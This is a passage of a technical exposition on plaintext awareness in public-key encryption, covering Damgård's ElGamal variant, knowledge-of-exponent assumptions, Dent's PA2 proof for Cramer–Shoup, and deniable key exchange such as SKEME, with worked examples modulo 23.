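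Computational PA2 accepts some creators that don't know their messages. Teranishi and Ogata take a secure scheme that is PA2 in the statistical sense and add an encryption of a random message to its public key, much as Bellare and colleagues had done in 1998. If a creator copies this ciphertext and submits it for decryption, no extractor can find the message. But under computational PA2, the extractor can return a random message of its own instead. The creator doesn't know the real message, and the scheme's secrecy prevents it from noticing the substitution. The modified scheme is therefore PA2 in the computational sense but not in the statistical sense, where a distinguisher with unlimited computing power could decrypt the ciphertext and compare the two messages.

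Computational PA2 therefore means that the creator could replace the decryption oracle with answers computed from its own view, and no efficient test would reveal the difference. This makes the oracle useless to an attacker, but it is a weaker claim than that nobody can produce a valid ciphertext without knowing the message.

### Damgård's scheme

In 1991, before anyone had defined plaintext awareness, Ivan Damgård had proposed a suitable scheme, a small modification of ElGamal, which is a standard encryption method based on discrete logarithms. In plain ElGamal, the receiver has a secret exponent x2 and publishes X2 = g^x2. To encrypt M, the sender picks a random y and sends Y = g^y and V = X2^y · M. The receiver computes Y^x2, which equals X2^y, and divides V by it to recover M.

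Damgård gave the receiver another secret exponent x1, with public value X1 = g^x1, and added W = X1^y to the ciphertext. Before decrypting, the receiver checks that W = Y^x1 and rejects the ciphertext if the check fails.

For a small example, work modulo p = 23 with g = 2, whose powers take 11 different values. Let x1 = 3 and x2 = 5, so X1 = 8 and X2 = 9. To encrypt M = 13 with y = 4, the sender computes:

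- Y = 2^4 = 16
- W = 8^4, which leaves remainder 2
- V = 9^4 · 13 = 6 · 13 = 78, which leaves remainder 9.

The ciphertext is (16, 2, 9). The receiver finds that 16^3 leaves remainder 2, which matches W, and that 16^5 leaves remainder 6. Dividing 9 by 6 modulo 23 gives 13, because 6 · 13 leaves remainder 9.

An extractor doesn't have x1 or x2, but it could decrypt with y instead, since X2^y is the mask on the message. It gets y from the Diffie–Hellman knowledge (DHK) assumption, under which anyone who receives g and X1 and outputs a pair (Y, W) with W = Y^x1 must know the y for which Y = g^y. The obvious way to make such a pair is to choose y and raise both g and X1 to that power. Someone who starts with a Y whose exponent they don't know would have to compute Y^x1 without x1, which is the Diffie–Hellman problem and is believed to be hard.

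The formal version is another game with an extractor. An adversary B receives g and a random X1 = g^x1 and submits pairs (Y, W). The extractor sees B's coins and must return the y for which Y = g^y whenever W = Y^x1. For other pairs, it may return anything. The assumption is that every efficient B has an efficient extractor that fails with only negligible probability.

The plaintext extractor for Damgård's scheme can then work as follows:

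1. Run the DHK extractor on Y and W to get y.
2. Check that g^y = Y and X1^y = W, and reject the ciphertext if either fails.
3. Return V / X2^y.

In the example, the DHK extractor returns 4. The checks pass because 2^4 = 16 and 8^4 leaves remainder 2. The mask is 9^4, which leaves remainder 6, so the extractor returns 9/6 = 13.

The creator may never have computed the message. It could choose y = 4, compute 16 and 2 honestly, and then pick V = 9 at random. It still counts as knowing 13, because it can get 13 from what it has with one division. In the same sense, an algorithm that receives g and g^x knows g^(x+1).

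The coins pose a less obvious problem. The DHK extractor reads the coins of B, which receives only g and X1, but a ciphertext creator also needs X2, so B must produce X2 before it can run the creator. If B chose x2 to do this, its coins would include part of the secret key, which the plaintext extractor doesn't have. B can instead draw a random number s and set X2 = s² modulo p, which gives a random element of the group without revealing its exponent. The plaintext extractor can take a square root of X2, which is easy modulo a prime, and present the root as B's coin. For X2 = 9, it would use 3 or 20. Birkett and Dent use a general form of this trick for any group whose elements one can sample reversibly.

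PA0 needs the DHK assumption only for a single pair. For PA1, the creator may choose each ciphertext after seeing the answers to earlier ones, so the assumption has to cover an adversary that chooses many pairs in the same way. Teranishi and Ogata report that Bellare and Palacio used this assumption to prove that Damgård's scheme and a "lite" version of a scheme by Cramer and Shoup are PA1. Damgård's scheme is IND-CPA secure under the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, which is that someone given g^x and g^y can't tell g^(xy) from a random group element. Under both assumptions, the scheme is IND-CCA1 secure.

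### Sampling ciphertexts blindly

Plain ElGamal has no W, so every pair of group elements is a valid ciphertext. A creator can make one by squaring two random numbers. With 10 and 7, it gets 100 and 49, which leave remainders 8 and 3 when divided by 23. The pair (8, 3) encrypts 16 under the key X2 = 9, but the creator can't tell that from the steps it took to make the pair.

No extractor can reliably find the right message here, because an eavesdropper could use it to decrypt any ElGamal ciphertext. For example, (16, 9) is an honest ElGamal encryption of 13 with y = 4. The eavesdropper can take square roots of both numbers, get 4 and 3, and give these to the extractor as the coins of a creator that made its ciphertext by squaring. The extractor would then have to return 13.

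This doesn't work against Damgård's scheme, because blindly chosen ciphertexts are almost never valid. For each Y, only one W passes the receiver's check, so a random W passes with probability 1/11 in the example and about 2^−256 in a group with 2^256 elements. The extractor can therefore safely reject.

The argument against plain ElGamal assumes that the extractor must return the correct message, as in the perfect and statistical versions. A computational extractor could answer the blind creator with a random message, and under the DDH assumption nobody would notice. It would still have to answer correctly for creators that chose y, so it would need a way to tell the two kinds of creator apart. Blind sampling therefore shows that an ElGamal creator may not know its message, but it does not prove that ElGamal fails computational PA1. A proof that plain ElGamal satisfies computational PA1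 would also establish its IND-CCA1 security, which has long been an open question. Wu and Stinson (2008), in *On The Security of The ElGamal Encryption Scheme and Damgard’s Variant*, proved only that it is one-way against attackers with an IND-CCA1 decryption oracle, under a knowledge assumption of their own.

Damgård's scheme has a different weakness. The receiver's check doesn't cover V, so an attacker who intercepts (16, 2, 9) can double the last number and submit (16, 2, 18). The check still passes, and the receiver returns 18/6 = 3, which is 2 · 13 modulo 23. The attacker divides by 2 and gets 13. The scheme is therefore malleable and not IND-CCA2 secure. Since it is IND-CPA secure under the DDH assumption, it can't be PA2.

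The DHK assumption doesn't help the extractor here because it covers only adversaries that start with just g and X1. This attacker also has Y and W, which it copied from someone else's ciphertext, so y was never among its coins. *A CCA Secure Hybrid Damgård's ElGamal Encryption* achieves IND-CCA2 security by encrypting the message with a symmetric method, but its proof still uses a knowledge-of-exponent assumption.

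According to Dent, Bellare and Palacio could not prove that any scheme was PA2. They suggested the full Cramer–Shoup scheme as a likely candidate, and Dent proved in 2006 that it is PA2.

### Testing the DHK assumption

Dent calls the DHK assumption "controversial". Under the assumption, every program that outputs correct pairs has an extractor, an efficient algorithm that recovers y from the program's coins. The extractor must exist even if the program is too convoluted for anyone to understand, but the assumption gives no indication of how it works. This differs from other hardness assumptions, which are claims that something can't be done.

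The assumption is also close to the conclusion it supports. The assumption is that whoever makes Y and W knows y, and the theorem is that whoever makes Y, W and V knows M. Getting from one to the other takes little more than a division. Naor warned about this kind of circularity in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003). In his example, a cryptographer bases a new signature scheme on an assumption that may be no weaker than the claim that the scheme is secure.

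Naor proposed judging assumptions by how easily someone could disprove them. Ideally, someone publishes a random challenge that people could solve if the assumption were false, and others can check a proposed solution quickly. Factoring meets this standard, because anyone can check the factors by multiplying them. Naor has two weaker categories for assumptions that take more work to test. In the weakest, the verifier may have to run the challenger's program to see whether it works.

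Naor places knowledge-of-exponent assumptions outside all three categories. Presenting a program that outputs correct pairs does not refute such an assumption, because it might still be possible to extract the exponents. A refuter would have to show that no efficient extractor exists for that program, and there are infinitely many candidates. He attributes the problem to the quantifier order "for every program there exists an extractor", the same order that allowed Bellare and Palacio to define plaintext awareness without random oracles.

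This objection is strongest when the goal is secrecy. If Damgård's scheme were not IND-CCA1 secure, someone could show this by running an attack on fresh keys. A proof based on the DHK assumption therefore justifies a testable claim with one that is much harder to test. Naor thinks a proof is interesting when it does the opposite. The objection is weaker when the goal is plaintext awareness itself. PA1 also requires every creator to have an extractor, so it is no easier to refute than the assumption, and it may be hard to prove without assuming something of the same form.

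In *The Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions and 3-Round Zero-Knowledge Protocols*, Bellare and Palacio replied to Naor by refuting KEA2, an assumption of this type that Hada and Tanaka had used to build a three-message zero-knowledge protocol. In KEA2, the adversary receives g, A = g^a, B = g^b and X = g^(ab), and has to output a pair (C, Y) with Y = C^b. It can do this by choosing an exponent c and outputting either (g^c, B^c) or (A^c, X^c). Under KEA2, these are the only ways, so an extractor can always find a c for which C = g^c or C = A^c.

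The assumption does not account for an adversary that combines the two methods by outputting C = g · A and Y = B · X, which is a correct pair. An extractor for this adversary would reveal a. In the same small group, if a = 3 and b = 5, then A = 8, B = 9 and X = 16. The adversary outputs C = 2 · 8 = 16 and Y = 9 · 16 mod 23 = 6, which equals 16^5 as required. If the extractor returns the c for which 2^c = 16, it returns 4, and a = c − 1 = 3. If it returns the c for which 8^c = 16, it returns 5, and a is the inverse of c − 1 = 4 modulo 11, which is again 3.

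Any extractor would therefore compute discrete logarithms, so KEA2 is false if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, as is widely believed. Bellare and Palacio repaired Hada and Tanaka's result with a new assumption, KEA3, that allows for such combinations.

Bellare and Palacio found no weakness in KEA1, which is the DHK assumption for a single pair. Their attack on KEA2 relies on multiplying together the two correct pairs the adversary starts with, (g, B) and (A, X). It doesn't work against KEA1 because the adversary there starts with only one pair, (g, X1), and multiplying that pair by itself produces only powers whose exponent the adversary knows.

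So an assumption can fall outside Naor's categories and still be open to refutation. But KEA2 was false because it left out a simple way of making pairs, and its refutation doesn't show how to refute an assumption whose flaw is less visible. Hada and Tanaka had also already had to correct an earlier formulation before KEA2 turned out to be false, which is some reason for caution. Bellare and Palacio accept that critics are right to object to "reverse engineering" an adversary, and say that their result doesn't address that objection. Cryptographers have continued to propose assumptions of this kind, and Kraiem (2019) began to sort them into classes in *Towards a Classification of Knowledge-of-Exponent Assumptions in Cyclic Groups*.

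Cryptographers soon found they could prove secrecy without the DHK assumption. Gjøsteen (2004), in *A new security proof for Damgård's ElGamal*, proved Damgård's scheme IND-CCA1 secure under an assumption that resembles accepted variants of the Diffie–Hellman problem. *Hybrid Damgård Is CCA1-Secure* (2008) credits Helger Lipmaa with a considerably simpler proof of the same result. Lipmaa (2011), in *On the CCA1-Security of Elgamal and Damgård’s Elgamal*, later showed that the DDH assumption is not enough by itself, so the proof needs a further assumption, though not one about what the attacker knows. The scheme needs the DHK assumption only for the claim that whoever makes a ciphertext knows the message inside it.

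## Cramer–Shoup encryption: meeting the strongest definition, 2006

Damgård's scheme is malleable, so it fails PA2, the definition in which the creator also receives ciphertexts from other people. In 1998, Shoup and Ronald Cramer presented a non-malleable scheme and proved it IND-CCA2 secure without random oracles. Its ciphertexts start with the same pair of group elements as Damgård's. In 2006, Dent proved that a version of it is PA2, making it the first scheme known to meet the definition. The proof uses several assumptions. The most contentious is DHK, under which anyone who produces such a pair must know the exponent used to form it.

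### The scheme

The version in Dent's proof is a hybrid. The public-key part delivers a fresh symmetric key, and an ordinary symmetric cipher uses that key to encrypt the message. As in Damgård's scheme, the receiver has secret exponents x1 and x2 and publishes X1 = g^x1 and X2 = g^x2. Here the receiver also has secret exponents s and t, and publishes S = g^s and T = g^t. To encrypt, the sender does the following:

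1. Pick a random y and compute Y = g^y and W = X1^y.
2. Hash Y and W together to get a number h.
3. Compute a check value, Z = S^y · T^(yh).
4. Derive a symmetric key from Y and X2^y, encrypt the message with it, and add an authentication tag that nobody can compute without the key.
5. Send Y, W, Z, the encrypted message and the tag.

The receiver checks that W = Y^x1 and Z = Y^(s + th), computes Y^x2 (which equals X2^y), derives the key and checks the tag.

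We can reuse the small group from the Damgård example, with p = 23 and g = 2. Let x1 = 3, x2 = 5, s = 2 and t = 4, so S = 4 and T = 16. With y = 4, the sender again gets Y = 16, W = 2 and X2^y = 6. If the hash of 16 and 2 is h = 6, then Z = 4^4 · 16^24, which is 9 modulo 23. The receiver computes 16^(2 + 4·6) = 16^26 and also gets 9.

An attacker who alters the encrypted message can't compute a matching tag, and altering the group elements doesn't help. Squaring Y and W gives 3 and 4, which pass the first check because 3^3 leaves remainder 4. Squaring Z gives 12, which would be the right check value if h were still 6. But h is now the hash of 3 and 4, which is a different number. If it is 1, the receiver expects the check value to be 3^6, which leaves remainder 16, and rejects the ciphertext.

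If the creator has received nothing from anyone else, the extractor works much as it does for Damgård's scheme. The DHK assumption provides y, and the extractor uses y to check Z and to compute X2^y, from which it derives the key. Intercepted ciphertexts are harder to handle because the creator doesn't know their exponents. Dent solves this by showing that these ciphertexts are no more useful to the creator than random bits.

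### Making ciphertexts from random bits

Dent calls a scheme simulatable if there are two efficient algorithms, f and f⁻¹, with these properties:

- f turns a random bit string r into a string that nobody can distinguish from a real ciphertext, even with a decryption oracle that decrypts everything else.
- f⁻¹ turns any string C in the ciphertext space into bits that f maps back to C, so f(f⁻¹(C)) = C.
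- f⁻¹(f(r)) looks like a fresh random string.

For Cramer–Shoup, f sets Y, W and Z to unrelated random group elements and fills the rest with random bits. The result is almost never a valid ciphertext. In the small group of 11 elements, only 11 of the 11^3 = 1,331 possible triples pass the receiver's checks on W and Z. In a group with 2^256 elements, a random triple passes with probability 2^−512. The receiver can use the secret exponents to distinguish f's output from a valid ciphertext, but nobody else can.

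To prove this, Dent replaces the parts of a real ciphertext one at a time. A result from Cramer and Shoup's own security proof allows him to replace W with an unrelated element and the symmetric key with a random one. He then replaces Z. If the creator receives q_E ciphertexts, the chance of noticing all these changes in the public-key part is at most

q_E · (2·DDH + TCR + KDF + (q_E + 4)/q),

where q is the size of the group, and the other terms are the advantages of algorithms that attack, respectively, the decisional Diffie–Hellman (DDH) assumption, the hash function and the derivation of the symmetric key.

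The algorithm f also has to be reversible. It can't just output g^r, because recovering r would mean solving the discrete logarithm problem. Dent instead cuts r into blocks, reduces each block modulo p, and outputs the first result that belongs to the group. For example, if the group is the powers of 2 modulo p = 23 and the first two 8-bit blocks are 97 and 200, the remainders are 5 and 16. Only 16 is in the group, so f outputs 16.

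To reverse this, f⁻¹ flips a coin. On heads, it writes a random block that leaves remainder 16, such as 62, and fills the remaining blocks with random bits. On tails, it writes a block outside the group and flips again. About half of all blocks fall outside the group, so the coin flips reproduce the right pattern. With 128 blocks, the method fails with probability about 2^−128.

### Bits that the extractor can't foresee

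The other half of the proof concerns a new definition, PA1+. As in PA1, the creator receives no ciphertexts from others, but it can also request fresh random bits while it runs. The extractor sees only the bits that the creator has received so far.

Dent proves that a scheme that is simulatable and PA1+ is also PA2. Suppose A is a ciphertext creator that can request ciphertexts made by others. Dent builds a creator B that runs A but receives only random bits. Whenever A requests a ciphertext, B requests a random string r and gives A f(r), which A can't distinguish from a real ciphertext. B is a PA1+ creator, so it has an extractor. The extractor for A applies f⁻¹ to each ciphertext A has received, which gives random bits that could have produced it, and passes those bits to the extractor for B. This construction doesn't depend on the plaintext creator P, which chooses the messages inside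 the ciphertexts A receives, so the same extractor works for every P, as PA2 requires.

This argument wouldn't work with PA1. B would have to draw every r from its own coins, and a PA1 extractor needs all of those coins at the start. But the extractor for A gets its bits by reversing ciphertexts, and it can't reverse a ciphertext that hasn't arrived yet.

Dent first posted the paper in August 2005, with a theorem that PA1 and simulatability imply PA2. He later withdrew the theorem because of a "subtle, but substantial error" in its proof, and proved the main result with a slight variation of the technique. He didn't say what the error was in his note on the withdrawal. It probably concerned the timing of the random bits, since the published proof uses PA1+ where the withdrawn theorem had PA1.

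Birkett and Dent use the square-root protocol to show why timing matters. In this protocol, a prover sends a number u and then must return a root of u or of u·y, depending on the verifier's random bit. Suppose y has no root, but a cheating prover has read the verifier's coins, so it knows each bit in advance. If the next bit is 0, the cheater picks any z and sends u = z². If the next bit is 1, it sends u = z²/y, so that u·y = z². Either way, it answers with z and passes every round. If the verifier flips each coin only after receiving u, the cheater fails half the time.

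A PA1 extractor can predict the creator's whole run, which puts it in the same position as the cheater who has read the coins. It loses this advantage when the creator draws fresh bits during the run. Birkett and Dent point out that the difference comes from two textbook descriptions of a randomised algorithm, one in which it starts with a tape of random bits and one in which it flips coins as it goes. The two are normally interchangeable, but they lead to different definitions of plaintext awareness.

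PA1+ is useful in the proof, and Birkett and Dent show that any IND-CPA secure scheme that is PA2 must also be PA1+, provided that it has enough possible messages. This is because real ciphertexts contain randomness, so a PA2 creator can get fresh random bits by hashing the ciphertexts it receives. A PA2 extractor therefore already has to handle a creator whose next step it can't predict.

### The assumptions, and two repairs

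The proof that Cramer–Shoup is PA2 needs the following:

- The DHK assumption holds in the group.
- The DDH problem is hard in the group, and its elements can be sampled reversibly.
- The hash function is target collision resistant, meaning that someone given a random input can't find another input with the same hash.
- The function that derives the symmetric key produces output that looks random.
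- The block cipher used for the encryption and the tag also looks random.
- All messages have the same fixed length.

Dent acknowledges that it is unclear whether the DHK assumption is true and calls proving plaintext awareness under weaker assumptions a major open problem.

Birkett and Dent found further mistakes when they revisited the proof in 2014. One mistake was that the proof that Cramer–Shoup is simulatable changed how the decryption oracle worked and never changed it back. They gave a simpler proof that avoids this mistake.

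Another mistake also concerned the random bits. The DHK extractor needs all of an algorithm's coins in advance, whereas a PA1+ creator keeps receiving new ones. In the repaired proof, the plaintext extractor makes up the bits that haven't arrived yet. At each decryption query, it restarts the DHK extractor with a new set of made-up bits and runs it on every ciphertext submitted so far. This is slow, since 1,000 decryption queries require extracting 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 exponents. The method still works because each pair Y and W has only one correct exponent, which the DHK extractor must return whatever the later bits are. An extractor that only had to give convincing answers could contradict itself from one restart to the next.

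The repaired proof also needs a stronger property of the group. The distribution of sampled elements must be almost identical to that of truly random ones, not just indistinguishable from it by efficient algorithms, because one step of the proof compares the extractor with an imaginary one that finds exponents by unlimited computation. Birkett and Dent consider this requirement minor, since the groups that cryptographers commonly use meet it.

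### A proof that assumes its own purpose

Cryptographers wanted to use plaintext awareness to prove IND-CCA2 security. But any simulatable scheme is already IND-CCA2 secure, an observation that Birkett and Dent credit to Martijn Stam. Suppose an attacker can tell which of two messages a challenge ciphertext contains 60% of the time. If we replace the challenge with f(r), which doesn't depend on either message, the attacker is right only 50% of the time. Measuring the attacker's success would therefore distinguish simulated ciphertexts from real ones, which simulatability rules out.

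The only known way to prove that a scheme is PA2 therefore starts by proving IND-CCA2 security, which PA2 was supposed to help establish. For Cramer–Shoup, the proof of simulatability even reuses much of the original IND-CCA2 proof. Dent acknowledges in his conclusion that the results are "of little use" to anyone who wants plaintext awareness to make security proofs easier.

He presents the theorem instead as evidence that PA2 schemes exist. Without an example, nobody knew whether any useful scheme could meet the definition. Birkett and Dent add that the models are worth studying in their own right, and that plaintext awareness gives some insight into why certain schemes resist decryption-oracle attacks. They also mention protocols that need plaintext awareness itself.

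The claim about existence holds if the DHK assumption is true. The claim about insight is weaker, because Cramer and Shoup's proof of IND-CCA2 security doesn't use DHK. The scheme would still be secure if DHK were false, so plaintext awareness can't be the whole reason decryption queries fail to help an attacker. As with Damgård's scheme, only the claim about knowledge depends on DHK.

The method has also worked for only a narrow range of schemes. Jiang and Wang, and independently Birkett, used it to prove that a related scheme by Kurosawa and Desmedt is PA2. Birkett also extended the result to a general form of Cramer–Shoup, replacing DHK with a broader knowledge assumption that covers other mathematical problems. As of 2014, every scheme known to be PA2 belonged to this family. Birkett and Dent left open whether other kinds of scheme could be PA2, and whether a proof could avoid simulatability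 or knowledge assumptions.

### The plaintext creator as an accomplice

Having an example doesn't settle whether PA2 is the right definition. Teranishi and Ogata showed that PA2 is "all-or-nothing", meaning that a PA2 scheme is either IND-CCA2 secure, the strongest kind of secrecy, or not even one-way. This is surprising because the definition of PA2 doesn't involve secrecy.

In their proof, P makes a ciphertext privately and uses any leak in the encryption to send it to A piece by piece. P then checks the answer A gets for that ciphertext and reports the result. This check would detect an extractor that often gave wrong answers, so the extractor has to return the right message almost every time.

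The final step turns this extractor into an attack. To decrypt a stranger's ciphertext, an attacker runs the same game under the stranger's public key, but has P spell out that ciphertext instead of one P made. P can no longer check the answer, so it always reports "correct". The extractor has no access to P's coins and can't distinguish the two cases, so it returns the stranger's message. This is impossible if the scheme is one-way, so the leak can't exist.

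The published sketch uses too few repetitions to make the channel reliable. If an eavesdropper's test has an advantage of μ, Teranishi and Ogata have P repeat each bit about 1/μ times, and A takes the majority. The number of repetitions actually has to grow with 1/μ². Suppose μ is 0.01 and the test is right 50.5% of the time. After 100 repetitions, the majority is hardly more reliable than a coin flip. After a million, the expected number of correct results is ten standard deviations above half. The extra repetitions slow the attack, but it still takes polynomial time, so the theorem still holds.

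The trick works because the extractor has no record of how P made the hidden ciphertext. The extractor can still decode P's signals just as A does, since it receives every ciphertext that A receives and has A's program and coins.

A doesn't know the message in that ciphertext either, in any ordinary sense, because it got the ciphertext from someone else and passed it on. The ban on submitting ciphertexts from the encryption oracle is meant to cover such cases, but it doesn't apply here because P's ciphertext reached A by another route. The definition therefore still requires A to know the message.

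Teranishi and Ogata also show that the all-or-nothing result fails for PA1, which has no plaintext creator. In some groups, computing g^(xy) from g^x and g^y is hard, but anyone can check whether a proposed answer is right. If the DHK assumption holds in such a group, Damgård's scheme is PA1 there. It is also one-way, because recovering an unknown message requires computing the mask. But it isn't IND-CPA secure, because anyone can check whether a ciphertext contains a particular message. Teranishi and Ogata give a similar example for the random oracle definitions, where the adversary itself chooses the messages for its encryption oracle.

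### Messages of any length

If P signals through the length of the ciphertexts, it doesn't need to repeat anything. Birkett and Dent used this channel in *Relations Among Notions of Plaintext Awareness* (2008) to prove that no one-way scheme for messages of unlimited length is PA2.

Their P uses three lengths. To spell out the ciphertext 101, it has the challenger encrypt a long message, a short one, another long one and an extra-long one, which marks the end. Even the "short" messages are long enough that their ciphertexts are almost certain to be longer than the one P is spelling out, which therefore isn't on the list of ciphertexts that A may not submit. The lengths differ enough for A to distinguish them with an error of at most 2^−λ per signal, where λ is the security parameter. The rest of the attack follows Teranishi and Ogata.

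The same argument applies to a scheme with a maximum message length, if that maximum grows faster than any polynomial in the security parameter. Dent had restricted Cramer–Shoup to fixed-length messages because his simulated ciphertexts had to have a fixed length, and this theorem shows that some such limit was necessary. A scheme can still accept shorter messages if the sender pads them to the maximum, but with a one-megabyte limit, a ten-byte message would then take up a megabyte. PA2 therefore rules out a main attraction of hybrid encryption, the ability to encrypt messages of any length.

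The restriction comes from requiring the extractor to work with every possible P, which is far more than the proof of IND-CCA2 security needs. It does not seem to be a defect in the encryption schemes, because an attacker in the IND-CCA2 game has no accomplice to pass it secret ciphertexts.

### Two plaintext creators instead of all of them

Birkett proposed a narrower definition, 2PA2. It replaces the arbitrary plaintext creators with the two that the security proof needs, one that always chooses the first of A's two messages and one that always chooses the second.

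Birkett and Dent prove that if a scheme hides the length of a message as well as its content, and is both IND-CPA secure and 2PA2, then it is also PA2. Their proof replaces an arbitrary plaintext creator P with one of the fixed ones, one request at a time. Anyone who noticed a replacement could tell encryptions of two different messages apart, which would break the scheme's IND-CPA security.

Birkett and Dent showed in 2008 that if a scheme with fixed-length messages is IND-CCA2 secure, it is enough to test PA2 with a plaintext creator P that ignores every request and always chooses the same message. Cramer–Shoup is such a scheme, so more complicated plaintext creators make no difference to whether it meets PA2.

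The two definitions differ when ciphertexts reveal message length. The plaintext creators in 2PA2 have no memory, so neither can make a ciphertext and spell it out over several requests. By sending them a short message and a long one, A can learn only which of the two creators it is dealing with, so the attack on schemes for messages of unlimited length doesn't work. Birkett says only that 2PA2 "does not appear to share" this disadvantage of PA2. The failure of one attack doesn't show that any such scheme is 2PA2, and the Cramer–Shoup proof doesn't provide an example because it relies on fixed-length ciphertexts.

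## Deniable key exchange: a use for the knowledge itself

Herzog and his co-authors thought that protocol analysis needed plaintext awareness, until Herzog showed that IND-CCA2 security was enough. In *Deniable Authentication and Key Exchange*, Di Raimondo, Gennaro and Krawczyk (2006) found a better candidate for an application that needs it. They wanted two people to agree on a key without leaving evidence that either took part. Their proof relies on one of those two people knowing what is inside a ciphertext, and they call this possibly the first natural application that "essentially requires" plaintext awareness.

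A deniable authentication protocol convinces the receiver that a message is genuine, but the receiver can't convince a third party (Di Raimondo and Gennaro, 2009, *New Approaches for Deniable Authentication*). A digital signature isn't deniable, because anyone with the public key can check it. Whistleblowers might need deniability, as Ostrev notes in *Deniable encryption, authentication, and key exchange*. A software company might also want to assure paying customers that their copies are genuine, without letting them pass on that assurance with pirated copies.

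### What Bob could have produced alone

Ostrev's basic example is a protocol with three steps:

1. Alice sends Bob a message m and a random session number s.
2. Bob picks a random key k, encrypts it under Alice's public key and sends her the ciphertext.
3. Alice decrypts k and uses it to compute a tag on m and s, which she sends back.

A tag is a short string that only someone with k can compute. Bob accepts the message because only Alice could have decrypted k. But Bob also has k, so he could have written the whole exchange himself, for any m, and showing it to a judge proves nothing about Alice.

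This argument assumes that Bob follows the protocol. The formal definition lets him run any efficient program, keep many sessions open at once and show the judge everything he has, including his coins. Let r be his coins, pk Alice's public key and T the transcript. The protocol is deniable if every efficient program for Bob has an efficient simulator S, which has no contact with Alice, such that for every efficient judge D

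|Pr[D(r, pk, T) = 1] − Pr[D(r, pk, S(r, pk)) = 1]|

is negligible.

### A ciphertext that incriminates Alice

Bob can cheat in step 2 by sending a ciphertext without knowing the key inside it. If the judge can see that Alice's reply depends on that key, Bob can't have written the reply himself.

Ostrev shows that this can happen even when the encryption is IND-CCA2 secure and nobody can forge tags. He starts with a secure encryption scheme and a one-way function f, and changes the scheme as follows:

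- Key generation also picks two random strings, u1 and u2. It adds f(u1) and f(u2) to the public key, and u1 and u2 to the secret key.
- Encryption puts a 0 in front of each ciphertext.
- Decryption also accepts one special string, a 1 followed by f(u1) and f(u2), and returns u1 and u2.

Like the 1998 scheme with a ciphertext in its public key, the new scheme is still IND-CCA2 secure because the additions are unrelated to anyone's messages. Ostrev also changes the tags. The key now has two halves, and Alice computes the tag with one and attaches the other to it in the clear. Forging a tag is as hard as before because it requires the half she keeps secret.

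Bob copies f(u1) and f(u2) from Alice's public key, puts a 1 in front and sends her the result. She replies with a tag computed with u1, and attaches u2. The judge applies f to u2 and finds that the result matches the value in Alice's public key. Bob would have had to invert f to find u2 himself, so Alice must have answered him and can no longer deny taking part. The judge can't check the tag without u1, so this isn't evidence of what she said.

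IND-CCA2 security doesn't prevent this because it protects only a challenge ciphertext. Here there is none, and the decrypted value is itself the evidence.

### Replacing Alice with an extractor

If the encryption is plaintext aware, a simulator can take Alice's place. It runs Bob's program with Bob's coins and picks the session numbers that Alice would have picked. Whenever the program sends a ciphertext, the simulator uses the plaintext extractor to get k, computes the tag and returns it. Ostrev's modified scheme has no such extractor, because the extractor would have to invert f.

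PA0 is enough if Bob opens only one session with Alice, and Ostrev proves that PA1 is enough for any number of simultaneous sessions. Bob's program receives the session numbers during its run. Fresh randomness of this kind made PA1+ necessary for Cramer–Shoup, but here the simulator plays Alice, so it can draw all the session numbers at the start and give them to the extractor.

If Alice simply decrypted whatever Bob sent and returned the result, the protocol would be deniable exactly when the encryption scheme was PA1. Both definitions require that an algorithm without the secret key can produce answers indistinguishable from hers.

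Alice's actual reply reveals less than the decrypted key, so a particular protocol may need less than PA1. For example, suppose that Ostrev's modified encryption scheme is built from a PA1 scheme, and that the protocol's tags look random to anyone without the key, even someone who has f(u1) and f(u2). The simulator can then answer the special string with a tag under a made-up key, and no judge will notice. This protocol is deniable although its encryption scheme is not PA1. The claim that deniability "essentially requires" plaintext awareness is therefore too strong if it means that every deniable protocol of this kind needs it. Ostrev's results show that IND-CCA2 security isn't enough in general and that PA1 is.

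The existence of an extractor is enough for a proof of secrecy, even if nobody knows how to write it. But deniability is a claim about what Bob could have done, and a judge might accept that a simulator exists while doubting that Bob could have found it. The 1994 extractor for OAEP avoids this problem because Bob could log his own hash queries and search them.

Other protocols use the same argument. In witness encryption, a sender encrypts a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. A prover can show that it has a solution by decrypting a verifier's ciphertext. *Explainable Arguments* uses plaintext awareness to prove that such a protocol is zero-knowledge. The verifier already knows the message, so it learns nothing from the prover's answer. Birkett and Dent mention a similar argument by Ventre and Visconti about commitment schemes.

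### SKEME and its many keys

SKEME, the protocol that Di Raimondo and colleagues analysed, is one of the foundations of the Internet Key Exchange standard. It uses the three-step protocol in both directions to authenticate a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Leaving out names and session numbers, Ostrev's version is:

1. Alice picks x and sends g^x, along with a key k_A encrypted under Bob's public key.
2. Bob picks y and sends g^y, a key k_B encrypted under Alice's public key, and a tag on g^x and g^y computed with k_A.
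3. Alice checks the tag and replies with her own tag on the two values, computed with k_B.

Both then compute the session key g^(xy). To fake Alice's part, a simulator picks x itself and extracts k_B from Bob's ciphertext.

The simulator also has to produce the session key. *From Information Theory Puzzles in Deletion Channels to Deniability in Quantum Cryptography* (2020) explains that Alice and Bob will use the key to encrypt and authenticate their later messages, which are deniable only if nobody can tie the key to either of them. Producing the key is easy in SKEME, because the simulator has x and can raise Bob's g^y to that power even if Bob doesn't know y.

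A harder problem is that SKEME has many users, each with a key pair, while PA1 and PA2 involve only one key pair. Suppose Bob talks to two honest users, Alice and Carol, and we try to replace their decryptions with extractors one at a time. To replace Alice's, we treat everything else as the ciphertext creator, including the generation of Carol's keys. Alice's extractor then reads the coins that produced Carol's secret key. When we try to replace Carol's decryptions, the creator includes Alice's extractor, which needs those coins, but PA1 doesn't allow a creator to have the coins behind the key it is attacking.

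Ostrev could not find a way around this, so he defines a multi-user version of PA1, in which one extractor answers for all the honest users, and proves that SKEME is deniable if its encryption scheme has this property. He doesn't know whether the property is stronger than ordinary PA1. Matsuda and Hanaoka study a construction by Dana Dachman-Soled that also needs awareness under many keys, and they note that the relation between this and the single-key version is not well known. For Damgård's scheme, one could assume a version of DHK that covers many public values at once, but this would strengthen an already controversial assumption. If Alice is the only honest user and Bob makes all the other keys from his own coins, ordinary PA1 is enough.

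Di Raimondo and colleagues also analysed SIGMA, a related protocol in which users sign their messages. Alice can't deny a signature, so SIGMA is only partially deniable. She may have to admit that she was active at some point, but she can deny what she said and to whom.

### Ciphertexts from outside

Bob may have intercepted a ciphertext that Carol sent to Alice. In Ostrev's proof, the simulator plays all the honest users, so it made Carol's ciphertexts and can look up the keys inside them. But it has no record of anything Carol sent before the simulation began.

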